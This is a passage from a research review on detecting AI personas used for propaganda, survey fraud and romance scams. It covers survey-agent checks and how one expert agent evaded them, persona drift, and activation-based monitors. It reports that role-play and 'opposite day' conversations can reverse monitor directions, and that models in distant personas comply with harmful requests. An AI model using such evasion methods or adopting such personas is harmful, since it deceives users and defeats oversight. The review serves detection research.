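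The experiments included no human participants for comparison, so they don't show how many real people a stricter check would exclude. In most trials, the program also sent its answers directly, without moving a mouse or typing in a browser, so a check based on mouse movements or typing could not have worked.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is far easier than staying on a managed survey panel. Companies that run panels can compare a respondent's behaviour across many surveys, examine their device, and look for unusual patterns across accounts. This is a good point, though one of the five authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code. According to Westwood's manuscript, the code for producing and analysing the answers is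 available, and only the scripts that submit answers to a survey are withheld, to prevent misuse.

### Checks that worked on survey agents

Prolific has since developed its own detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), it flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems, one of which Prolific had built, and none of 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. The detector then flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

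The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three chatbots that took the survey did better than people on nearly all measures. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author and a Prolific employee, concludes that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the detector.

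A more open test appeared in October 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 checks on 211 people who took the survey in person, so that there was no doubt they were human. Some checks were useless because people failed them too often, and others because the AI agents passed them. Five separated the groups well:

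- the speed, rhythm and pattern of typing and pasting
- a reverse shibboleth in several parts
- two instructions in transparent text, which a program reading the page can see but a person can't
- reCAPTCHA, a Google service that looks for automated behaviour

The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of these as a possible AI agent.

| Respondents | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|
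| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with some human help | 66.7% |
| Agents by experts who had not seen the survey | 100% |
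| Agent by an expert who could practise on the survey | 0% |

The checks also caught every commercial agent that used a strengthened version of Westwood's prompt and worked without human help. These agents came from several companies. The checks did not depend on recognising a particular model's writing, which is a considerable advantage over the text classifiers.

The figures for the survey companies are harder to interpret because some people at home look up answers or paste text, which might make them fail. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. A person who gets help from a chatbot is a problem for a survey but is not a synthetic persona.

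The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 minutes for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody could make money this way, which would give ordinary fraudsters little reason to try, but a propagandist doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, 52 respondents would cost about $324, although the propagandist would also need accounts on the panel and advance knowledge of the checks. The agent's designer did not try to bypass reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking the terms of service, so the result covers only the other four checks.

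These checks mostly measure how the respondent operates the page, whatever character the model is playing, so they would probably work as well on a value-prompted persona as on a demographic one. Their use outside surveys is limited. Someone who receives a message from the caring friend can't see how it was typed, although a messaging company perhaps could. The checks would also miss a scam worker who types a model's suggestions by hand, because the typing is human.

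A sudden rise in responses can expose fake survey respondents without any sophisticated check. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey that was expected to receive about 60 responses in total. It received 32 in its first three weeks but had 2,334 by the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. The jump was obvious, even though each answer might have looked plausible by itself. An operator could make the increase harder to notice by adding only a few respondents at a time.

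High consistency might also be a clue that a model wrote the answers, because *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that the answers of 37 models looked more internally consistent than human data.

### How well people spot synthetic accounts

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that researchers used to rely on open questions to expose bots because they expected strange or irrelevant answers to be easy to recognise. That is no longer a safe assumption. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people recognised AI-generated texts only 40% of the time. The review doesn't report how often they mistook human texts for AI-generated ones, so the figure doesn't show how well they could tell the two apart.

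A five-day experiment gives a better idea of what happens on social media. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a small social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots promoted four messages, such as support for a wealth tax. They had learned when to post, follow or stay quiet through trial and error in simulations, which rewarded them for influencing people and penalised them if an automated detector suspended them. Each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected, without finding out whether they were right.

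Men's F1 score for finding bots was 0.45 and women's was 0.44, which is poor. If the scores cover all 305 accounts, a participant who reported every account would have scored 0.42. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and others 0.15, perhaps because native speakers knew more about the American political issues that the bots discussed. People aged 35 or over scored 0.57 and younger people 0.34.

The comparison by education is the most surprising and the least trustworthy. Participants with at least a master's degree scored 0.07, and the rest scored 0.54. But the first group contained 72 of the 86 active participants, and men and women both scored about 0.45, which is hard to explain if most participants scored close to zero. The sample was also unusual, since 84% of the people recruited were men and nearly all had a degree. They came from Mechanical Turk, which later had the worst results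 in both audits of survey fraud.

La Gatta and colleagues found that combining people's reports with an automated detector worked better than using either alone. In earlier studies, usually more than half of the accounts that people identified as bots were real, so a platform that suspended accounts based on such reports alone would punish many innocent users.

These bots had no value prompts, but people's own values may affect which bots they notice. La Gatta and colleagues cite evidence that political bias makes people worse at spotting some bots, but they describe these in one place as bots that share the person's views and in another as bots that oppose them. If people are worse at spotting bots that share their views, an operator could make a persona harder to detect by matching its displayed values to the audience's.

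### What a test on value prompts would need

A detector for value-prompted personas would need to do more than recognise machine-written text. Many people use a chatbot to correct their English or shorten a post, but their own values still guide what they say. A text detector might flag their posts and miss messages from a scam worker who rewrites a model's suggestions.

To isolate the effect of the value prompt, researchers could have one model write posts on the same topics with and without it, and compare both sets with posts by real people. They should leave some values and some models out of the detector's training data, then test the detector on those. If it worked only on values it had seen in training, it would probably have learned the vocabulary of the prompts.

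The human comparison group should include people with unusually strong values, such as religious leaders, environmental activists and ambitious entrepreneurs. They are the people most likely to resemble a persona built around a single value, and an average over all users could hide a high false positive rate among them. Each group would have to be fairly large. Even if a detector flagged none of 300 activists, researchers could be 95% confident only that its false positive rate for activists was below about 1%.

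## Measurements of consistency: are synthetic personas too stable?

A detector can recognise a persona by its values only if value prompts produce some pattern that real people seldom show. The leading candidate for such a pattern is unusual consistency. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, argued that AI personas keep their views and manner so steady across topics that investigators could use this to find them. If so, the coherence that makes value-prompted personas worrying would also make them easier to detect. Yet other researchers have found that models gradually drift out of character, which would make synthetic personas less consistent than people.

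### Eight political personas

Olejnik wrote eight short persona descriptions, ranging from far left to far right. Each also specified a tone, a communication style and a general stance, such as agreement or scepticism. Four models played the personas, all small enough to run on a good home computer, including one built into Google's Chrome browser. In each of 180 threads from r/changemyview, the forum that the Zurich researchers used, each persona replied once to the original post and once to the comment that the poster had found most convincing. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused.

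One of the four models, Qwen3 30B, also judged the replies. Its score for ideology was

$$I = 0.6A + 0.3S + 0.1M$$

where $A$ is how well the content matched the persona's ideology (1 to 5), $S$ is how strongly the reply expressed it (1 to 5), and $M$ is 1 if the reply contained typical cues, such as nationalist themes for the far right, and 0 otherwise. The highest possible score is 4.6.

The persona mattered much more than the model, which explained at most about 5% of the variation in ideology scores and in persona fidelity. The models' average ideology scores were 3.39–3.75 for replies to the original post and 3.88–4.05 for replies that had to counter an argument. The share of far-left and far-right replies that counted as extreme also rose, from 42–64% to 69–85%. Investigators might therefore learn more from an account's arguments than from its standalone posts.

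As evidence of consistency, Olejnik reports that a typical persona's ideology score varied across topics by only about 6% of its average. But the experiment included no human writers, so it can't show that people would vary more. Olejnik proposed looking for excessive consistency as a way to detect personas, but didn't build or test a detector.

The scoring may also exaggerate the personas' consistency. The judge knew which persona each reply was supposed to express, and some scores had almost no room to vary. For example, the sarcastic far-right persona averaged 4.5 or 4.6 with every model when countering arguments. Olejnik also cites small changes in fidelity between contexts, but the judge produced these scores by rating the same reply twice, with and without seeing the thread, so they measure the judge's consistency rather than the persona's. The two personas whose ideology scores varied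 most were a far-left and a far-right one, which conflicts with Olejnik's suggestion that extreme personas are the most consistent.

### Characters that fade

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had reached a very different conclusion a year earlier. They told 21 models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's novels and 50 real people. Each model first chatted about an unrelated subject, such as chess or grammar, and then answered the 40-item values questionnaire that Yehudai and colleagues later used. The researchers measured consistency by correlating the characters' rankings after different chats. For example, if Gandalf rates benevolence higher than another character does after a chat about chess, he should also do so after a chat about grammar.

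The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 0.43 when playing fictional characters and 0.50 when playing real people. In studies that followed people over time, the corresponding figures were 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Changing the subject of a short chat therefore changed the models' rankings more than years of growing up changed people's. All 21 models did worse than people when playing characters. On a related measure, which compares the order of one respondent's own values, a few did about as well as people when not playing a character.

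As the chat grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's score for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15. Each character's values still ranked in much the same order whatever the subject of the chat. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters all drifted towards a similar set of values. Someone who examined one account late in a long conversation might therefore find quite consistent values, but not the ones the operator had chosen.

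Those models are now old, but newer ones drift too. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in dialogues of over 100 rounds. The characters gradually lost their style and background knowledge, and their personality scores moved towards those of the same model without a persona. They faded more when users wanted practical help, such as a travel plan, than when users asked about the character. At first, the personas also complied with harmful requests more often than the model without a persona, but this difference shrank.

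Personas seem to drift towards the model's polite default. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic personas on two of three models became much less hostile over 100 turns, and cold personas became warmer on all three. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), simulated social media users moved towards neutral opinions. A contemptuous propagandist persona could therefore soften noticeably in a long argument, while a caring friend persona has less room to drift because it starts close to the default.

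But the default assistant character can also shift. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models' internal activations moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems, but hardly at all when users asked for help with code. The caring friend persona mainly has emotional conversations, so its character may be less stable than its kindness suggests.

### Does repeating the instruction keep a persona stable?

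Olejnik's models received the persona description immediately before each short reply, whereas Kovač and colleagues' models received it only once, at the start of the conversation. As a conversation grows, the description becomes a smaller part of the text the model uses to predict its next words, and some researchers suspect that this weakens its influence. This difference could explain why one study found stable personas and the other did not.

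A test of that explanation should keep the persona the same while changing the conversation. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. Seven models were asked to play people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), chosen because observers can rate its symptoms with a standard psychological questionnaire. Three language models acted as observers, and on a sample of 20 texts their ratings closely matched those of five psychologists.

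Across roughly 3,500 fresh conversations, the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in the observers' ratings. In 18-turn conversations, the visible symptoms of the strongest persona fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18, but its answers to a questionnaire about itself hardly changed. A model can evidently keep describing its character correctly after it has partly stopped acting in character, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires.

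In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested reminders directly. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and again had models rate the ADHD symptoms, this time on a scale from 0 to 54.

| What the model received during the conversation | Symptoms at the start | Symptoms at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
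| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The full persona description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Up to five corrections tailored to its recent behaviour | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Repeating the full description slowed the drift by 35 to 38%, depending on the schedule. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply. Scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches of conversation with the full description and fell by an average of 5.2 over stretches without it. Part of this difference comes from the steep decline at the beginning, before any reminders, but the pattern suggests that a reminder helps while it is visible and that its effect fades quickly afterward.

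Reminders didn't fully restore the persona, though. The last rating, which covered one reply with a reminder and one without, was still only half the starting score. The accumulated conversation may itself pull the model away from its character. Olejnik's personas had both a fresh description and almost no conversation behind them, so that experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The subject of the conversation also affects how much a persona drifts. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports that questions that kept returning to situations where ADHD symptoms would show reduced drift by up to 97%, without repeating the persona. Some apparent drift may therefore happen because the conversation has moved to subjects that don't bring out the character. Olejnik's threads were political, which gave political personas a constant reason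 to express their views.

An account can also stay consistent by drawing on its own earlier posts. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), six models played Korean citizens debating public policy. When the prompt didn't state a persona's position, 40 to 50% of personas changed sides over three rounds. When one line in the first round stated it, only 0 to 27% did, depending on the model. Later rounds omitted the line, but the personas could see what they had already said. When the researchers hid those statements before asking for a final opinion, 14 to 65% changed sides. A value prompt names a value without giving a position on every issue, so a persona's opinions might shift even if its stated value didn't.

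Other results don't fit the repetition explanation. Kovač and colleagues found low stability after only three messages, when the instruction can't have been far back. In Zhang and colleagues' frozen-story experiment, the characters stayed recognisable throughout, and they faded as the text grew only when the models had no explicit descriptions of them.

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 personas values based on answers to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as unemployment benefits. Over half failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, but only 2 to 6% drifted afterwards under the stricter of two scoring rules. Personas told to be persuasive failed most often, which is a problem for anyone using them for propaganda. Removing demographic details raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44%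 to 71%, though on a smaller set of personas, so a plain value prompt may work better than a detailed biography.

How often the persona's description is repeated therefore explains part of the disagreement. An operator who uses a separate request for each public post should get more stable personas than one who lets a single private conversation run for weeks. But repeating the description won't necessarily help if the persona was wrong from the start.

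### Tidy opinions and unreliable answers

The studies also disagree because Olejnik measured how closely replies matched a description, while Kovač and colleagues measured whether characters kept their places relative to one another. Political personas with very different views can all match their descriptions quite well, but characters with similar values can easily swap places after small random changes.

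In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that a persona can be too consistent in one respect and not consistent enough in another. They gave three models the demographic details, party and ideology of people who had answered American surveys. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's opinions. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the models, exaggerated the correlations most.

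But when asked the same question again, personas gave the same answer less often than people did. Common ways of making Qwen's personas more varied, such as adding a life story, left their reliability at 33 to 59% of the human level. Demographic personas' opinions tend to fit together more neatly than real people's, but the personas reproduce them less reliably. A detector that looked for both features might do better than one that looked only for steadiness, although nobody seems to have tested this on accounts.

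*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with real accounts. Models replied to political posts on X that 1,186 real users had also replied to. When DeepSeek's prompt identified a user only as a Republican, about 45% of its replies leaned Republican. With the user's profile and past posts, the share rose to 95%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The label alone produced weak consistency, even though the model received it for every reply. A value prompt contains more than a label but much less than a posting history, so its effect could fall in between.

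### A value-consistency test

A test for suspicious consistency would start with an account's posts on several different topics. A program would score each post separately for how strongly it expresses a value, without knowing who wrote it. The scores would need an adjustment for topic, because almost anyone sounds more benevolent when writing about a sick friend than about parking fines. The test would then calculate the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary:

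$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the adjusted score on topic $t$, $\bar{x}$ is the account's average and $n$ is the number of topics.

Suppose a person's posts on five topics score 2, 5, 3, 6 and 4 for benevolence, a standard deviation of 1.58, while a synthetic persona's posts score 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5, a standard deviation of 0.45. The test would compare each standard deviation with those of real people who write about similar topics, and would flag an account only if its scores varied less than almost anyone's. Real differences could be much smaller than in this invented example.

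The test's main weakness is that it can mistake a committed activist for a synthetic persona. If an environmental campaigner scores 6, 6, 6, 5 and 6 for universalism, the standard deviation is also 0.45. More posts wouldn't solve this, because the campaigner really is consistent. As Bang and colleagues point out, political scientists have long found that people who follow politics closely have more consistent opinions than others, so the test would tend to flag some of the most engaged citizens. Posts about football or cooking might help, if campaigners express the value less in them and personas continue to display it. But some campaigners express it whatever the topic, and an operator may have no reason to make a persona write about football.

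A paid spokesperson would be just as hard to classify, because the spokesperson is human but an employer decides which values to display and may approve every post. Low variation would correctly indicate that someone is managing the message, but not whether a machine wrote it. Flagging such an account might help a platform find undisclosed paid campaigns, but suspending it as synthetic would be a mistake.

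With few posts, people can look consistent by chance. If everyone's true standard deviation were 1.58 and scores followed a bell curve, about 1 person in 13 would have a standard deviation of 0.45 or less on three posts, compared with about 1 in 87 on five posts and 1 in 7,000 on ten. Nudo and colleagues required at least 50 earlier posts per user to estimate political leaning and writing style. The false Iranian journalists, who each published about one article a month, would have needed over four years to reach that threshold.

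Some personas are also meant to vary. To make survey simulations more realistic, Bang and colleagues gave each simulated respondent a few lasting differences from their party's usual views. In one of their main tests, this brought the links between unrelated opinions close to human levels, with nearly human reliability. The overall pattern of correlations still differed from the human pattern more than two human samples differed from each other. However, a test based only on low variation would probably miss such personas, and it would also miss personas that vary because the model is drifting.

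Drift might also help identify a synthetic persona. A hostile persona that grows kinder during a long thread could become hostile again when the operator's software starts a new conversation and gives the model the persona description again. People also calm down and later start new arguments, so investigators would have to check whether the cycle was unusually regular.

### How accurately can values be read from posts?

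The test depends on reading values from short texts, which adds errors of its own. If these errors are random and independent of the true scores, the observed variation combines the two:

$$s_{\text{observed}}^2 = s_{\text{values}}^2 + s_{\text{error}}^2$$

If the invented scores are exactly right and a program reads them with a typical error of 1 point, the expected standard deviations become about 1.87 for the person and 1.10 for the persona. With an error of 2 points, they become 2.55 and 2.05, and the persona's consistency hardly stands out.

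Existing programs may be too crude for this. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a classifier that labels a sentence as supporting one of Schwartz's values, opposing it or neither. If it labelled every post by the persona and the activist as supportive, both would have a standard deviation of zero. Posts unrelated to the value are another problem. Counting them as neutral would create variation that doesn't reflect changing values, while leaving them out could reduce an account's history to a handful of posts.

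Larger models can give finer scores, but it is hard to establish the right score. Atif and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to identify values in whole conversations, after finding that human annotators agreed with it more than with GPT-5.2. They still describe such judgements as subjective and their percentages as approximate. Human raters also disagree with each other. Two of Jang and colleagues' researchers rated how far 105 short debate statements appealed to the common good, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADHD symptoms were evidently much easier to rate, perhaps because the questionnaire lists specific behaviours.

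To validate the test, researchers would need post histories from people whose identity was certain and who had consented to their use. Using posts from before chatbots became common would help ensure that people wrote them unaided. Several annotators should score each post independently, and the writers could rate how strongly they meant to express each value, so that researchers could estimate the reading error. The writers should also complete a values questionnaire twice, some months apart, to help researchers tell a real change in values from a misreading of the posts.

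The synthetic accounts should use value prompts in separate posts and in long conversations, because the two methods may leave opposite traces. For each method, researchers would measure how many personas the test detected and how many activists, spokespeople and ordinary users it wrongly flagged. A simpler first step would be to apply Olejnik's scoring to real people who have replied in many threads on the same forum, with a judge that isn't told which accounts are synthetic. If committed human partisans were as steady as the eight personas, researchers would have little reason to build the larger test.

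## Measurements inside the model

The company that runs a language model can look for a persona's values in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, as well as in the persona's posts. Researchers have found patterns in activations that correlate with particular traits and values. A company might use these patterns to detect a deceitful persona before it sends a message, or to tell whether a persona's values come from a prompt.

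### How to turn activations into a score

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every word fragment. In Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers often average one layer's lists over a whole reply to represent it as a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

To measure benevolence, they collect replies that express it and replies that don't, average the points in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

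$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{r \in R_+}\bar{a}(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{r \in R_-}\bar{a}(r)$$

Here $R_+$ is the set of $n_+$ replies that express the value, $R_-$ is the set of $n_-$ replies that don't, and $\bar{a}(r)$ is the average activation for reply $r$. The result is a difference-of-means direction, which points from the typical reply without the value to the typical reply with it. The score of a new reply is its projection, meaning how far it lies along that direction:

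$$s(r) = \frac{\bar{a}(r)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose a model had only two activations. Two benevolent replies lie at (4, 5) and (6, 7), averaging (5, 6), and two other replies lie at (1, 3) and (3, 1), averaging (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The benevolent average scores (3 × 5 + 4 × 6) / 5 = 7.8 and the other average scores 2.8. A new reply at (4, 4) scores 5.6, just above the halfway point of 5.3, so a monitor would classify it as benevolent.

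The subtraction cancels only what the two groups have in common, so if the benevolent replies also happened to be longer, the direction would partly represent length. To check what a direction represents, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it writes, and see whether the replies change as expected.

### Values from training and values from a prompt

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* to compare the values a model expresses by default with those it expresses when prompted. They had models answer 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, first without a system prompt and then with a system prompt to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini marked which replies expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time. For each value, they calculated one direction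 from the unprompted replies and another from the prompted ones. They worked mainly with two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the analysis on four others.

The trained and prompted directions for the same value partly overlapped. Han and colleagues isolated the distinct part of each by removing whatever it shared with the other, then steered the models with the two original directions and the two isolated parts. The table gives the rise in questionnaire scores for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten values and five languages, along with the variety of wording in English replies to dilemmas.

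| Direction added | Rise on a six-point values questionnaire | Share of two-word sequences that were distinct | Frequent words when steering towards achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.74 | 36% | work, project, high |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 34% | achievement, growth, goals |
| Trained part only | 0.47 | 40% | provide, consider, term |
| Prompted part only | 1.62 | 20% | achieve, excellence, goal |

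The prompted part has a strong effect on its own and makes the model repeat the value's textbook vocabulary. The trained part has little effect on its own but is associated with more varied wording. A text detector could look for repeated textbook vocabulary, although the difference between the two complete directions is small.

The shared part of the two directions seems to contain most of the meaning. The researchers' map of the shared parts for all ten values resembled Schwartz's circle, but their map of the differences did not.

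The prompted directions also share a component. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the trained direction from the prompted one. The ten remainders had an average similarity of 0.476, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0. One common direction accounted for 48 to 68% of the variation among them. Steering models along it made them more likely to follow instructions unrelated to values, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation, and to obey prompts that conflicted with their safety training. The researchers concluded that this direction represents compliance with instructions.

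The method for calculating the prompted directions makes this plausible. Every prompted reply came with an instruction to express a value, so the replies that expressed the value were also the ones in which the model complied. Subtracting the two averages therefore captures compliance as well as the value. The unprompted replies had no such instruction.

### How this could reveal a value prompt

If prompted values come with a compliance signal and trained values don't, a company could look for that signal. In the two-number example, suppose the trained direction for benevolence is (3, 4) and the prompted one is (7, 1). The prompted direction is the trained direction plus an extra part, (4, −3). Starting from the neutral average of (2, 2), a model that is benevolent by default moves to (5, 6), while one prompted to be benevolent moves to (9, 3).

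| Reply | Score on the trained direction | Score on the prompted part |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, at (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Benevolent by default, at (5, 6) | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Benevolent because of a prompt, at (9, 3) | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The two benevolent replies are equally benevolent, but only the prompted one scores high on the prompted part. These activations are invented, and real ones would overlap much more.

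Han and colleagues suggest that the prompted part could help detect attempts to exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions, but they did not build a detector. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations, to distinguish replies that expressed a value from replies that didn't. It reached an F1 score of about 0.95, but this is a different task from distinguishing prompted values from default ones.

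A detector based on compliance with the prompt would probably raise many false alarms, because businesses routinely give models instructions about tone and character. A shop's cheerful assistant complies with its prompt as much as a fraudster's persona does. A company that serves the model can also read the prompt, so it has little need for activations to find an instruction such as "you value benevolence".

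The method would be more useful when nobody has stated the value. The questionnaire experiments showed that some models can infer a person's values from completed answers, and the Iranian opposition group had Claude imitate an activist's posts. Whether personas built from such examples produce the same compliance signal is unknown. A test should include these personas, ordinary business prompts, and replies that express the value equally strongly with and without a prompt.

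### Monitoring for particular traits

Researchers have tested activations more thoroughly for monitoring traits than for finding prompts. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a system that takes a trait's name and description, generates prompts that encourage and discourage the trait, and calculates a difference-of-means direction from the replies. The work focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), and used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

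To test the directions as monitors, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from strongly discouraging a trait to strongly encouraging it. The model's activations before it began its reply predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. A company could therefore intervene before the user saw anything. But the test was fairly easy, because the prompts openly pushed the model towards or away from the trait, and anyone reading them could have made similar predictions.

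The sycophancy direction is the most relevant to romance fraud. When Anthropic applied it to a large collection of real chatbot conversations, some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high. A persona that courts its victims might also score high, but so would a legal companion app.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the same method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly by default and steering added little. Empathy and trustworthiness were natural in both models, as were most of the caring traits of a good schoolteacher. A monitor for empathy would therefore give high readings for the ordinary assistant too, which would do little to distinguish it from the caring friend.

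Neither model defaulted to excessive validation, premature reassurance or overstepping boundaries through intimacy, and a psychologist independently judged these behaviours undesirable in a clinician. They may be better signs of emotional manipulation than kindness is. But a careful fraudster could avoid them, and Zeng and colleagues did not test whether they distinguish fraud from friendly conversation.

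The method can also fail on openly malicious traits. When the researchers prompted gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused to produce any examples, so they had no average to subtract from. They got a usable direction from a fine-tuned version of the model instead. A company could do the same with its own model, but it would first have to train a version that misbehaves.

### Monitoring distance from the assistant

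A company may not know in advance which trait to look for. *The Assistant Axis* offers a more general measure of how far the model has moved from its default character. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. To find the axis, they averaged the activations for the roles that the model had fully adopted and subtracted the result from the average for the default assistant. Consultants and analysts lie near the assistant's end of the axis, while ghosts and hermits lie near the other.

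To test whether the axis predicts harm, the researchers gave models a role and a harmless question, recorded where the reply fell on the axis, and then sent one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model complied. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explained about 15 to 27% of the variation in compliance. Models near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers, so a company could use the axis to decide which conversations to examine more closely.

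The axis measures a persona's distance from the assistant, not its moral character. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon complied with harmful requests more often. The angel prompt quoted by Anthropic describes "a celestial guardian embodying pure benevolence", which is similar to a value prompt for benevolence. A monitor that flagged every distant persona would therefore flag the angel as well as the demon.

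A kind but more ordinary persona, such as the caring friend, might not be far from the assistant. In versions of the models without assistant training, steering towards the assistant's end produced more helpful human characters, such as therapists and consultants. The caring friend might start close to these characters and drift away as conversations become emotional. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted from the assistant and gradually presented itself as the user's romantic companion. A romance scammer would want similar behaviour, but here it happened without any operator.

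The researchers also used the axis to limit drift, by pushing activations back into the normal range whenever they moved too far from the assistant. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used personas to get around safety training, without lowering performance on standard tests. This method would do less against a persona whose individual replies are harmless.

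### When the persona changes the measurement

All these monitors assume that a direction represents the same trait when the model changes character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* challenges this by recalculating trait directions while models played different prompted personas. The same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction depending on the persona. The differences were consistent and corresponded to differences in how well monitors worked. Monitors built on the default assistant may therefore work less well as a model moves away from it, which is when a company most needs them.

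The two-number example shows how this could happen. A monitor calibrated on the assistant uses the direction (3, 4) and gives the neutral reply at (2, 2) a score of 2.8. Suppose that under another persona the same trait moves activations by (−4, 3), to (−2, 5). The score is still 2.8, so the monitor misses the trait. In real models, the directions for the same trait probably differ less between personas, which would weaken the signal without removing it.

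The scores along a direction can even reverse during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer accordingly. After a few exchanges, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Scores along a direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

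The researchers recalculated the factual direction to withstand this trick, but it reversed again in longer role-plays, including one in which the model began describing itself as a god. The reversal affected only questions about the subject of the conversation, while scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. A company that checked its monitor with general questions could therefore wrongly conclude that it worked.

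Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) describes a probe trained to predict which tasks the default assistant would choose, using Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-122B. The probe partly worked on other prompted personas. An evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. This is much weaker than the 0.87 or more it achieved for the assistant, but it shows that the personas share some internal mechanisms.

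The probe's scores, however, depended on the persona. Harmful tasks scored lower than harmless versions of the same tasks with Gemma's default assistant, but higher with the evil persona. The direction seems to represent what the current character prefers, so a monitor that treated high scores as a sign of safety would be wrong about the evil persona. The probe also failed almost completely on a sadistic persona that the researchers created by fine-tuning Qwen.

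One possible remedy is to include many personas when building the monitor. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, recorded activations from honest and deceptive characters, and from flattering and blunt ones. They found the main directions along which the characters' activations differed, and trained probes using only those directions. For most combinations of training and test data, these probes worked better on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the full activations, though they sometimes did worse on data similar to their training data. The experiments covered only two small Llama models, so it is not yet known whether the method works on the models that companies deploy.

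### Who can look inside

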